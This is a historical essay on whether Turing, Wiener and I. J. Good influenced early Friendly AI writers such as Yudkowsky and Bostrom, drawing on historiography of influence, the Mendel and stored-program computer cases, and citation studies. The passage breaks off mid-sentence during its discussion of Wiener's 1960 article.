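# Did Turing, Wiener and Good shape early Friendly AI writing, or were they cited afterwards?

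## Who are the claimed ancestors, and what is in dispute?

Short histories of AI safety, the field concerned with reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, tend to begin with Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, three mathematicians who wrote about the dangers of intelligent machines between the late 1940s and about 1970. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, gives a typical account. Its historical paragraph starts with the fiction writers Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, then cites warnings from Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960, and adds that Good drew attention to rapidly self-improving machines in 1966. The next paragraph turns to "this century" and mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

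Read strictly, such a passage claims only that the three men wrote first. Other authors also claim that earlier writers influenced later ones. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century "have had a profound influence on later thinkers". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* says that Wiener's worries "have no doubt influenced" those of his successors.

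People retelling a history can easily mistake an earlier idea for an influence on a later one. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that the mathematician John von Neumann "came very close" in 1949 to the idea that Good later made famous. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a community article by pedrochaves that summarises Muehlhauser's series, says Good based his work on von Neumann's. That may be true, but the fact that von Neumann came close to the idea first is not evidence that Good drew on his work.

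The question is whether the people who founded Friendly AI, roughly between 1996 and 2005, got their ideas from Turing, Wiener and Good, or already had the ideas and found the three men's work afterwards. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, doubted that the question was worth asking. He commented under Muehlhauser's timeline that knowing who first had an argument did little to show what people should do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and could help in estimating how often people reach such conclusions independently. The second reason has some weight, because agreement among people who worked out the same danger separately is modest evidence that the reasoning is natural once someone takes intelligent machines seriously, and their agreement counts for much less if they all learned it from one paper.

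### The three men

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Lists of Friendly AI's ancestors usually cite a 1951 remark instead, in which he said he expected thinking machines to overtake people and eventually take control.

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His books *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) made him a public critic of careless automation. AI safety writers generally cite his article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in May 1960.

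I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician, worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. This would lead to runaway gains, which he called an "intelligence explosion". According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, Good wrote the paper in 1965 and it formally appeared in 1966, which is why lists give both years.

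### The early Friendly AI writers

The early Friendly AI writers, who are the claimed descendants in this history, met mostly by e-mail. One mailing list, Extropians, was founded in 1991 for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and human life. According to Muehlhauser, ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public first came up there, in hundreds of discussions. The public record of those discussions is incomplete because early subscribers had agreed to keep their posts private. Muehlhauser at first said the record began in 1998, but Wei Dai found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Someone may still have recommended Good or Wiener to the whole list during its first five years or so, and outsiders have no way to check.

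Yudkowsky, born in 1979, joined the list as a teenager and wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. Two years later the economist Robin Hanson invited him and 33 others to comment on an essay about the Singularity by the novelist Vernor Vinge. Thirteen did, and the argument continued among the Extropians. Yudkowsky thought that one of the commentators, the transhumanist philosopher Max More, had underestimated how unlike humans an AI would be. This disagreement prompted him to begin "Coding a Transhuman AI", which by 2000 had grown into his first long account of a self-improving, friendly machine. Around then he also started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list for people who wanted to discuss the Singularity without having to defend the idea first.

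The institute grew out of a gathering in May 2000 hosted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Yudkowsky talked there with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about setting up a body devoted to the problem, and the three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the purpose stated on its tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and this wording stood until 2006. Burden and colleagues write that the institute later turned from building advanced AI to the safety problems it would pose, and that nobody is sure exactly when this happened.

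In April 2001 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians an "open commentary" version of his theory, before its official launch. Version 1.0 of the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June.

The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *Timeline of AI safety* puts the renaming in 2013 and Burden and colleagues put it in 2012; 2013 is the better date, since the institute announced the change that January. The institute reissued its old papers under the new name, so a reader who dates them by their title pages will get some of them wrong. For example, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* carries MIRI's letterhead, but its abstract describes the aims of "the Singularity Institute".

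Four other people belong in the group:

- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher born in 1973, joined the Extropians list in 1995. In a paper of 1997 he asked whether anyone could program a superintelligence in advance to be good, and in 2003 he published the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that its members had discussed the risk from AI for years before it became a main subject of their academic research, around 2010.
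- Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, took part in the mailing-list discussions and praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared. He later became a leading promoter of research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task.
- J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote on nanotechnology, published on ethics for machines in 2000.
- Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, started the company Adaptive A.I. in 2001 to build a general intelligence.

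Goertzel and Voss were trying to build general AI, Bostrom worked in academic philosophy, and Yudkowsky had no formal education past high school age. They did not form a school of thought and will not all have read the same books, so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the rest.

### Friendly AI, seed AI and the Singularity

Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI", with a capital F, as a technical term. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction that appeared on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website in May 2001, defines it as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. The article contrasts such a machine with the hostile ones in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The definition concerns a machine's actions rather than its manners, so a charming machine that harmed people would not be Friendly.

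In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked which design features and cognitive architecture would produce a benevolent machine. He thought an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, in ways that its designers' decisions would affect. As Burden and colleagues summarise the proposal, the AI's main goal would be to become more Friendly, and it would revise its notion of Friendliness as it gained experience.

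A seed AI is a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. The first version only has to program well enough to produce an improved version of itself. That version is a slightly better programmer and finds improvements its predecessor missed, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, humans have written very little of the running program, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to settle its goals at the start. In the scenario he regarded as the default, the first self-modifying AI to pass human ability would have, at least potentially, close to absolute physical power, and the important question was how much of that power a Friendly AI would choose to use.

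Yudkowsky's argument clearly resembles Good's. Both rely on the same feedback, although Good described machines designing other machines and Yudkowsky described a program revising itself.

The Singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. People forecast partly by imagining what other people will do, and they cannot do this for minds that think better than they do. The Singularity is therefore a limit on prediction, while the intelligence explosion is a mechanism that might bring the world to that limit. The Singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion, because superhuman minds that arrived slowly would still be hard to predict. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the two as one, explaining that later authors renamed Good's explosion "the Singularity". The distinction matters for tracing influence, because an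 author who wrote "Singularity" in the 1990s very likely took the word from Vinge and may or may not have heard of Good.

### Four possible answers

The first possibility is direct influence, in which a writer read the earlier text and it changed what he argued. Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in 2011, is a clear case, though one outside the period. He came across Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine before he knew the words "transhumanism" or "Singularity", and it changed his view of what mattered. It is unclear whether anything similar happened to the founders a decade or more earlier.

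Influence is mediated when an idea reaches someone through another person's book, essay or story, and the recipient may not know where it started. Good's ideas certainly had such a route to the Extropians. Burden and colleagues point out that Vinge's 1993 essay draws heavily on Good, and the Extropians were reading Vinge.

Independent arrival means that a writer reached a similar idea without reading the earlier text or learning of it second-hand. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner seems to be an example in this field. His analysis of the risks of advanced AI, in a 2004 book, agreed with Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's on the basic points. According to a 2013 post on MIRI's own blog, quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, he seemed to have reached those points independently of them.

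The last possibility is that the citation was added later. In this case, people are already using an argument when someone discovers that an eminent person made it decades before, and later papers cite that person in their opening paragraphs. This need not be dishonest. Scholars are supposed to credit earlier work, and a new and odd-sounding field has an obvious reason to welcome an association with Turing. But such a citation shows what the author knew when he wrote the paper, possibly years after he formed the idea.

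These thinkers could have shaped early Friendly AI writing and still have been cited only afterwards. Suppose a teenager in the mid-1990s reads Vinge and builds on his argument about self-improving machines without having heard of Good. Ten years later, while preparing a paper for academics, he looks up Vinge's source and cites Good in the first sentence. Good influenced him through Vinge but not through the paper he cites, so the question of whether Good shaped his thinking could fairly be answered yes or no.

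The parts of an argument can also have separate origins. A writer might take the mechanism of self-improvement from Vinge, take the machine that follows orders too literally from a short story, and work out the remedy alone. Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion about the whole subject, that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed from person to person rather than coming from "a Few Great Men."

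### Why the three may need different answers

For Turing, the difficulty is whether early Friendly AI writers could have read his warning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that his remark about machines taking over appeared in a piece published after his death, and dates its publication to 1996, the same year as "Staring into the Singularity". It also says that he raised the matter only there, whereas *TASRA* cites two texts from 1951, so the sources disagree about how many places a reader could have found the warning. Turing also referred in that piece to *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has banned machines, so a later writer who sounds like Turing may only have been reading Butler or one of the many novelists who came after him.

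Wiener's work was easy to find because he was famous and wrote for the general public. The doubt is over which of his writings a later writer could have learned from. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) picks out passages from his two books about a new technology with enormous potential "for good and for evil" and about people who use machines to control other people, neither of which is the Friendly AI problem. His 1960 article, which discusses the purpose that people put into a machine, is a close match. The earliest mention of the resemblance to Yudkowsky's thinking recorded in *Timeline of AI safety* is by the writer Jonah Sinick in 2013.

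Good left the most to trace, since he supplied a distinctive phrase and Vinge passed his argument on. Muehlhauser cites papers by Good on the subject from 1959, 1962, 1965, 1970 and 1982. In the 1959 paper, he already wrote of giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge's readers would have met the 1965 argument, but that doesn't show whether any of the early Friendly AI writers knew the other four papers.

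## How can a historian tell influence from resemblance?

The case for counting Good among Yudkowsky's sources starts from the similarity between their arguments. Similarity alone proves little, because people working separately often reach the same result. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Merton (1963), an American sociologist of science, remarked that scholars had kept rediscovering even this pattern, and added that the point was not to ask who said it first.

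People often arrive at the same idea independently, and a historian has to rule that out before claiming influence. How hard that is depends on the idea. Anyone who imagines a machine cleverer than people may go on to imagine it taking charge, so two authors who share that thought need not be connected. Coincidence is much less likely if they also share a peculiar example or a coined word.

### The trouble with precursors

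The French philosopher and historian of biology Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995) thought that historians should stop looking for precursors. In "The Object of the History of Sciences", a 1966 lecture, he described a precursor as someone who supposedly travelled part of a road that another person finished later. He objected that historians join the two stretches without checking that they belong to the same road. The earlier thinker may have been asking a different question, with different concepts, so that his answer looks like half of ours only in hindsight. Moro Abadía (2009), in *Presentación*, connects this argument with Canguilhem's phrase "virus of the precursor", the habit of searching the past for forerunners of modern scientific reasoning.

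Historians find it hard to stop looking for precursors. Braunstein, Moya Diez and Vagelli (2019), in *L'épistémologie historique*, note that looking for the precursors of historical epistemology, Canguilhem's school, would be paradoxical because the school is known for attacking the idea of a precursor. Yet the abstract of *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology*, a 2024 article on the virus of the precursor, calls him one of the school's "main precursors".

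Canguilhem's objection has some force against the usual account of Wiener. Wiener may not have been working on the same problem as someone trying to design a self-improving AI, even if one of his sentences suits that person's purposes well.

Merton's own criticism of precursor-hunting, in a 1967 essay on the history of sociological theory, is easier to apply because it distinguishes degrees of resemblance. In a rediscovery, the earlier and later statements are substantially the same. In an anticipation, they overlap, but the earlier author does not draw out the same implications. In an adumbration, the earlier author only dimly foreshadows the later idea and follows up almost none of the consequences. Merton called it "adumbrationism" when people hunt for such foreshadowings in order to belittle a new idea as old. They find them because they already have the finished idea and know what to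 look for. People who compile ancestors for AI safety usually want to dignify the field, but they search in the same way and will find foreshadowings just as easily.

In *Kafka and His Precursors*, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges (1951) described the same effect in literature. He listed older texts in which he thought he could hear Kafka's voice. Cafe Irreal reprints them in *Kafka's Precursors (according to Borges)*: a paradox of Zeno's, a fable by the Chinese writer Han Yu, two pieces by Kierkegaard, a poem by Robert Browning, and stories by Léon Bloy and Lord Dunsany. They all resemble Kafka's work but do not all resemble one another, which Borges considered the most significant fact about them. He wrote that "each writer creates his precursors," in the sense that nobody could have noticed what these texts had in common before Kafka wrote.

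To apply Borges's idea to the ancestors of AI safety, a historian can ask whether a reader in 1970, knowing nothing of what came later, would have grouped Turing's remark about machines taking control with Wiener's 1960 article and Good's paper. Such a reader might plausibly have paired Turing with Good, but Wiener's place beside them is less obvious. Borges was writing about what readers perceive, so his point does not exclude influence. A later writer can "create" a precursor in Borges's sense and also have learned from him. Kafka, for instance, did read Kierkegaard.

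In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that science textbooks mention only the parts of old work that bear on the field's present problems, so students suppose that earlier scientists were working on those problems all along. His best example is Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the mathematical relation, but he rarely discussed forces and did not explain falling by a uniform one. Newton did not intend to mislead anyone, but in giving Galileo credit he read his own theory into Galileo's.

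Kuhn also thought that scientists rewrite their own pasts. In later accounts, the chemist John Dalton gave the impression that he had worked from early on at the problem of the proportions in which elements combine. According to Kuhn, he came to that problem only when he was close to solving it. Historians need the same caution with a founder's recollection of what he was thinking twenty years earlier.

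### Quentin Skinner's conditions

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the English historian Quentin Skinner set out strict rules for claims of influence and attacked historians of political thought for crediting old authors with modern doctrines. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's role in making law. Modern scholars had debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a later argument, which Marsilius could not have known, about how the Roman Republic lost its liberty. He was following Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom. Skinner also objected to the claim that Locke "anticipated" Berkeley, because Locke can hardly have meant to anticipate a later philosopher.

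Historians who avoid talk of anticipation often talk of influence instead. An argument in one book reminds them of an earlier book, and they suppose that the later author had it in mind. To explain a doctrine in a later writer, B, by the influence of an earlier one, A, Skinner required at least three things:

1. The doctrines of A and B are genuinely similar.
2. B could not have found the doctrine in any writer other than A.
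3. The similarity is very unlikely to be random. Even if B could have taken the doctrine from A, the historian still has to show that B did not work it out independently.

When Skinner revised the essay for a 2002 collection, he replaced the first condition with a requirement for evidence that B had studied A's works. This was an improvement, because the 1969 version would in principle let a historian argue from the text alone.

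Quentin Skinner believed that well-known claims of influence did not meet his conditions. Historians had traced a line from Machiavelli through Hobbes, Locke and Bolingbroke to Burke, although Hobbes never explicitly discusses Machiavelli and Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes. Burke could have found Bolingbroke's opinions in many pamphlets by opponents of the Whig governments. The psychologist B. F. Skinner set similar conditions in *Verbal Behavior*, in a passage republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2025). To prove a borrowing, he wrote, one must find a similar passage that the author could have read and show that the author was unlikely to write such a thing for other reasons. Hermerén's *Influence in Art and Literature* (1975) likewise treated similarity and contact as necessary but not sufficient.

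Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, argued that even a writer's own statement that a great predecessor influenced him doesn't establish the influence. The historian learns only that the writer made the claim, and perhaps that he believed it. The writer might have picked up the predecessor's views from intermediate sources and named only the predecessor because the association was flattering, or to hide a more relevant but less impressive source. Skinner concluded that historians have no procedure for turning such testimony into evidence of the relationship itself. This goes too far. Skinner himself later named the philosopher R. G. Collingwood as a major influence on his work, and presumably expected readers to believe him. Testimony deserves much more weight when the writer gives it early and gains nothing by it. But the motives Skinner lists are a real concern here,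 since Good is a more respectable name to cite than the novelist Vinge.

The main objection to the 1969 conditions is that nobody can meet them. Skinner admitted that the last would be very hard to satisfy. The second is not much easier, because it requires the historian to know everything B might have read or heard, including conversations that left no record. Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of influence-tracing, concludes that proving intellectual influence is practically impossible, and that even a proof would leave much of a person's thinking unexplained. The historian Francis Oakley replied to Skinner in the 1990s with a case where the evidence is good, because seventeenth-century English constitutional writers had named the medieval church reformers whose arguments they were using.

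The second condition also gives wrong answers when an idea is available in two places. Suppose B read the same argument in A and in C, and A convinced him. B could have found the argument elsewhere, so the claim that A influenced him fails the condition even though it is true. Anyone who read both Vinge and Good would be in this position. The conditions are better used as a guide to what strengthens a claim than as requirements it must meet, and a historian who uses them this way can reach only probable conclusions.

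### Mendel and the geneticists of 1900

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), crossed pea plants and reported in an 1866 paper that the offspring of self-fertilised hybrids showed the dominant and recessive forms of a trait in a ratio of about three to one. Few authors cited the paper over the next 34 years. In the spring of 1900, the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each published related results. In the textbook version, the three found Mendel's laws independently and then learned that he had published them first.

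Historians have since questioned most of this. De Vries announced his results in a short French note that did not mention Mendel but used his terms "dominant" and "recessive". Correns, who was close to publishing himself, noticed the terms and quickly wrote a paper with Mendel's name in the title. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued in 1979 that this was a move in a dispute over priority. Correns could no longer be first, but crediting the law to Mendel meant that de Vries was not first either. On this reading, the dispute made Mendel the founder of genetics before anyone had closely studied what he had been trying to do.

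Correns said that he worked out the explanation in the autumn of 1899 and read Mendel only afterwards. In 1995 the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger reported finding an extract, dated April 1896, from Mendel's paper among Correns's research notes. Correns may have forgotten it, or may not have grasped its importance until his own peas led him to the same explanation. Either way, the extract casts doubt on his independence, which a historian relying on his published account would have accepted.

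Canguilhem's question, whether an earlier and a later thinker were working on the same problem, also applies to Mendel. In "Mendel No Mendelian?" (1979), Robert Olby argued that Mendel was addressing an older problem, whether crossing could produce new species, and that he lacked the later concept of paired hereditary factors. Daniel Hartl and Vítězslav Orel defended the traditional view in 1992, arguing that Mendel understood quite well what he had found.

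Mendel's paper shaped genetics after 1900, whether or not it had prompted the experiments that revived it. The English biologist William Bateson read it that year, published a translation with a book-length defence of it in 1902, and built a research programme on it. Mendel's influence therefore has to be judged person by person and date by date. He had almost no influence on biologists before 1900 and an enormous influence on Bateson, while his effect on the three rediscoverers is still disputed.

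### Turing and the stored-program computer

The other useful case concerns Turing himself. In "On Computable Numbers" (1936) he described an imaginary universal machine that could read a coded description of any other machine of its type and imitate it. Its instructions and data shared one tape. A stored-program computer likewise holds its instructions in memory, so users can change its task without rewiring it. John von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" (June 1945) was the first widely read design for such a computer. Did von Neumann get the idea from Turing?

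The philosopher Jack Copeland and the logician Martin Davis have argued that Turing supplied the fundamental idea. Von Neumann certainly knew Turing, since both were at Princeton in the late 1930s and von Neumann offered Turing a post as his assistant in 1938. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled in a 1972 letter that von Neumann had urged him to study Turing's 1936 paper around 1943 or 1944, and credited Turing with the fundamental conception.

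The historian Thomas Haigh disagreed in his 2014 article "Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer". The First Draft does not mention Turing, and the engineers whom von Neumann had joined had their own practical reasons for the design. They were finishing ENIAC, an electronic calculator whose operators set up each new problem with cables and switches, which could take days. They expected a new type of memory to hold thousands of digits cheaply, and it made sense to put the instructions there too. Early in 1944, before von Neumann arrived, one of the engineers, J. Presper Eckert, had written about storing control information on magnetic discs.

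In 2020 Haigh and Mark Priestley published new evidence that von Neumann knew Turing's universal machine well and thought it "simple and neat". They still argued that von Neumann, though he had read and admired Turing, had not learned how to design a computer from Turing's paper. The dispute had moved from whether he read the paper to whether anything in the design came from it.

Some of the disagreement is about what "stored-program concept" means. Haigh, Priestley and Crispin Rope split it into separate ideas about hardware, the organisation of the machine and the form of its code. Turing may well have taught von Neumann the general principle that a machine can treat instructions as data. He is much less likely to have contributed the memory technology or the layout of the processor. There was also an indirect route, because the only publication von Neumann cited in the First Draft was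 a 1943 paper on idealised nerve cells in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts mentioned Turing's machines.

There is therefore strong evidence that von Neumann had read Turing, but only weak evidence that he owed him a specific debt. Frankel's letter is the best testimony for the debt, but he wrote it almost thirty years after the event, when Turing's name already carried prestige in computing. The discipline's main professional society had named its highest prize after Turing in 1966.

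### What a citation can show

Most evidence about the early Friendly AI writers will be weaker, because it will show only whether they cited Turing, Wiener and Good. Sociologists of science have studied what citations mean and give several reasons to be cautious about treating them as evidence of influence.

People cite works they have not read. In 2003 the engineers Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury tracked misprints in references to a famous physics paper. Many citing authors had repeated the same wrong volume or page number, evidently because they had copied it from someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cited the paper had read it. That figure is probably too low, since a person can read a paper and still copy the reference, but copying on this scale means that a correct citation is weak evidence of reading.

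Writers also fail to cite work that influenced them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts examined a small sample of papers on the history of genetics in 1986 and found references for only about 30 per cent of the influences they could detect in the text. In literature, authors may prefer to appear original. Anheier and Gerhards surveyed German writers to study this "anxiety of influence" in *The Acknowledgment of Literary Influence* (1991). They held that a writer's willingness to name others is related to the structure of the surrounding literary world. Essays and mailing-list posts seldom have reference lists, so influences go unacknowledged in them even more often than in journal papers.

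Sometimes an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its author, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". For example, people rarely cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix. The idea of self-improving machines may have become this familiar among the Extropians by the late 1990s.

In "Cited Documents as Concept Symbols" (1978), the information scientist Henry Small examined the sentences in which chemists cited highly cited papers. On average, close to nine in ten citations of a given paper used it to stand for the same idea. The reference had become a symbol for that idea, and a newcomer could learn its meaning from other people's usage without reading the paper. If "Good 1965" is such a symbol for the intelligence explosion, citing it shows only that a writer knows what it stands for. To show that the writer had read Good, a historian would need to find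 the writer using something from the paper that other people do not repeat.

### Five tests

The cases suggest five tests to apply to each of the three men, and to each early writer separately.

1. *Access.* Could the writer have obtained the text before he formed the idea, and is there any sign that he did? A book in every library meets the minimum. A dated extract like the one in Correns's notes is much better.
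2. *Acknowledgement at the time.* Did he name the source while he was working the idea out, even in a letter or a post? An acknowledgement made before the name carried prestige counts for more than one in a paper meant to impress academics.
3. *Specific borrowing.* Does his text share something with the earlier one that two people would be unlikely to produce separately, such as a coined term, an odd example or a mistake? De Vries's use of "dominant" and "recessive" aroused suspicion for this reason.
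4. *Absence of another source.* Could he have got the same thing from Vinge, from a novel or from a friend? If so, the earlier author may still have influenced him, but the likeness no longer shows it.
5. *What would have differed without the text.* If nobody had written it, would the later argument have been missing, or later, or worse? Eckert's memo makes it likely that someone would have built stored-program computers without the 1936 paper.

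Failing the access test rules out direct influence, but not mediated influence. The other four tests can be met to varying degrees. The last is the hardest to apply because it concerns a history that did not happen, but it comes closest to what people want to know when they ask whether Good mattered.

### How much does silence prove?

For some early texts, the only evidence will be that the author did not mention Turing, Wiener or Good. How strongly that omission counts against influence depends on how likely a writer influenced by them would be to leave them out, compared with a writer who was not influenced by them.

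Some invented numbers make the reasoning clear. Suppose that the odds are even, before anyone opens the text, that Good influenced a certain writer. Suppose also that a writer influenced by Good would fail to mention him with probability 0.3, and that an uninfluenced writer would fail to mention him with probability 0.95. The second figure is below 1 because someone can cite Good for form's sake. The text turns out not to mention him. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Good did not influence the writer is

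0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.76.

The probability that Good did not influence the writer has risen from 50 to about 76 per cent. That still leaves roughly one chance in four that the writer was influenced by Good and did not say so.

The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.3, which would suit a scholarly paper with a full bibliography. For an informal essay by a teenager who rarely cited anyone, 0.8 might be fairer. The same calculation then gives a 54 per cent probability that there was no influence, barely above even. Missing records, such as the Extropians' private early posts, also weaken the case against influence.

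With the original numbers, a mention of Good is stronger evidence than the lack of one. An influenced writer would name him with probability 0.7 and an uninfluenced one with probability 0.05, so a mention raises the probability of influence from 50 to about 93 per cent. This holds only while uninfluenced writers seldom cite him. Once Good has become a standard reference, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, again invented, and a mention would raise the probability of influence from 50 to only 60 per cent.

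Omissions in texts by the same author are seldom independent evidence against influence, because a person who leaves out his sources in one essay will probably leave them out in the next. Two texts that omit a source would bring the probability against influence to about 91 per cent if they were independent evidence, but two by the same author will usually bring it to less.

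## What did Turing, Wiener and Good write, and who could read it?

Turing spoke about machines overtaking people in two BBC radio talks of about 1951. Wiener addressed a scientific society in December 1959 and published his lecture in the journal *Science* the following May. Good first described his "explosion" at an IBM laboratory in December 1958 and was still writing about it in the 1980s. When the early Friendly AI writers began work, any large library held some of these texts, but others were very hard to find.

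### Turing's two talks

Turing gave "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (c.1951) on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. According to the chapter of that name in Jack Copeland's edition of his writings, a guest spoke each week and a panel then discussed the talk. The mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi were regulars. Turing questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for them. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience under a teacher with two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain. Pleasure would tend to make the machine keep doing what it was doing, and pain would break up its habits so that it tried something else.

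At the end, Turing asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machines had begun to think, it would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In Butler's novel, according to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a philosopher suggests that machines may evolve consciousness, enslave people and supersede them, and the Erewhonians destroy all their machinery.

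Turing described machines that improve by learning and conversing. He did not describe them designing better machines or discuss what goals they would have once they were in control.

The BBC broadcast the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. Turing's mother recalled that he avoided the first broadcast but found the courage to listen to the repeat, according to *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, another chapter in Copeland's edition. Turing's main aim was to show that it was reasonable to call computers brains. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes the climax at length. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

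Turing compared the danger from machines with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. He said hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen, but people didn't worry about it because they had lived with pigs and rats for a long time without seeing them get much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, so he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

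Turing raised the prospect of superior machines in two texts, as *TASRA* states, but he predicted only in the Manchester talk that they would take control.

### Was Turing joking?

In her 2015 article "Mocking AI Panic", the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read Turing's remarks as a joke at the expense of people who feared computers. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, gives the same reading and calls him "a voice of sanity" amid the hysteria of the 1940s. One newspaper predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and the press found a trial version of Turing's ACE computer almost as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing enjoyed teasing reporters, and told them that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. According to the post, he was teasing the alarmists too, and cited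 *Erewhon*, a satire, to signal his irony.

The two scripts support this less well than the post suggests. The post's central passage runs together remarks about undying machines, the power switch, *Erewhon*, and the pig and the rat, as if Turing had made them all in one speech. He mentioned *Erewhon* in Manchester and the pig and the rat in the talk of 15 May, so the first remark can hardly have shaped how listeners understood the second. The post also reports that he called the prospect "remote" but leaves out "but not astronomically remote". The omission matters because Turing went on in the same sentence to say that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety".

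Still, Turing was plainly having fun. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle. Gonçalves accepts the irony but argues that it had a serious point. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, which would be odd for a throwaway joke. He thinks Turing was satirising intellectuals who protected their own position, and that he sincerely hoped learning machines would outdo them and help distribute power.

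Gonçalves's account fits the texts better. Turing made fun of his listeners' sense of superiority, but he seems to have meant the forecast seriously. If he was also looking forward to the machines' success, "warning" is too strong for the Manchester talk. He recommended no precautions in either talk beyond his passing mention of the power switch.

People who take Turing literally have also quoted him incompletely. Muehlhauser lists the Manchester talk in his timeline as an early argument for a rapid machine takeover, but he ends the quotation at "take control", just before the reference to *Erewhon*. Readers who know the passage only from the timeline cannot see that Turing was referring his listeners to a novelist.

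### Wiener's article in *Science*

Wiener had made his main point well before 1960. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he retold stories about wishes that go wrong and warned against letting machines that follow instructions literally make decisions for people. According to Freethink, an editor at *The New York Times* asked him in 1949 for an essay on the coming machine age, rejected two drafts, and then asked for the first one again in order to combine them. Wiener declined. In the draft that survives, he wrote that machines would do what people asked them to do and not what people ought to have asked. The essay was never published, according to Markoff (2013), who described it in a newspaper. Early Friendly AI writers are very unlikely to have seen it.

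Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the article that AI safety writers cite, began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He wanted his audience to reject the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

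Wiener first argued that people may be able to understand any machine in principle and still understand it too late, because it works so fast that it finishes its task before they work out what it was doing. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. He argued that preventing disasters would require people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance.

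He then explained how a machine could surprise its maker, using programs that played checkers, or draughts. A simple program gives each possible move a score, such as

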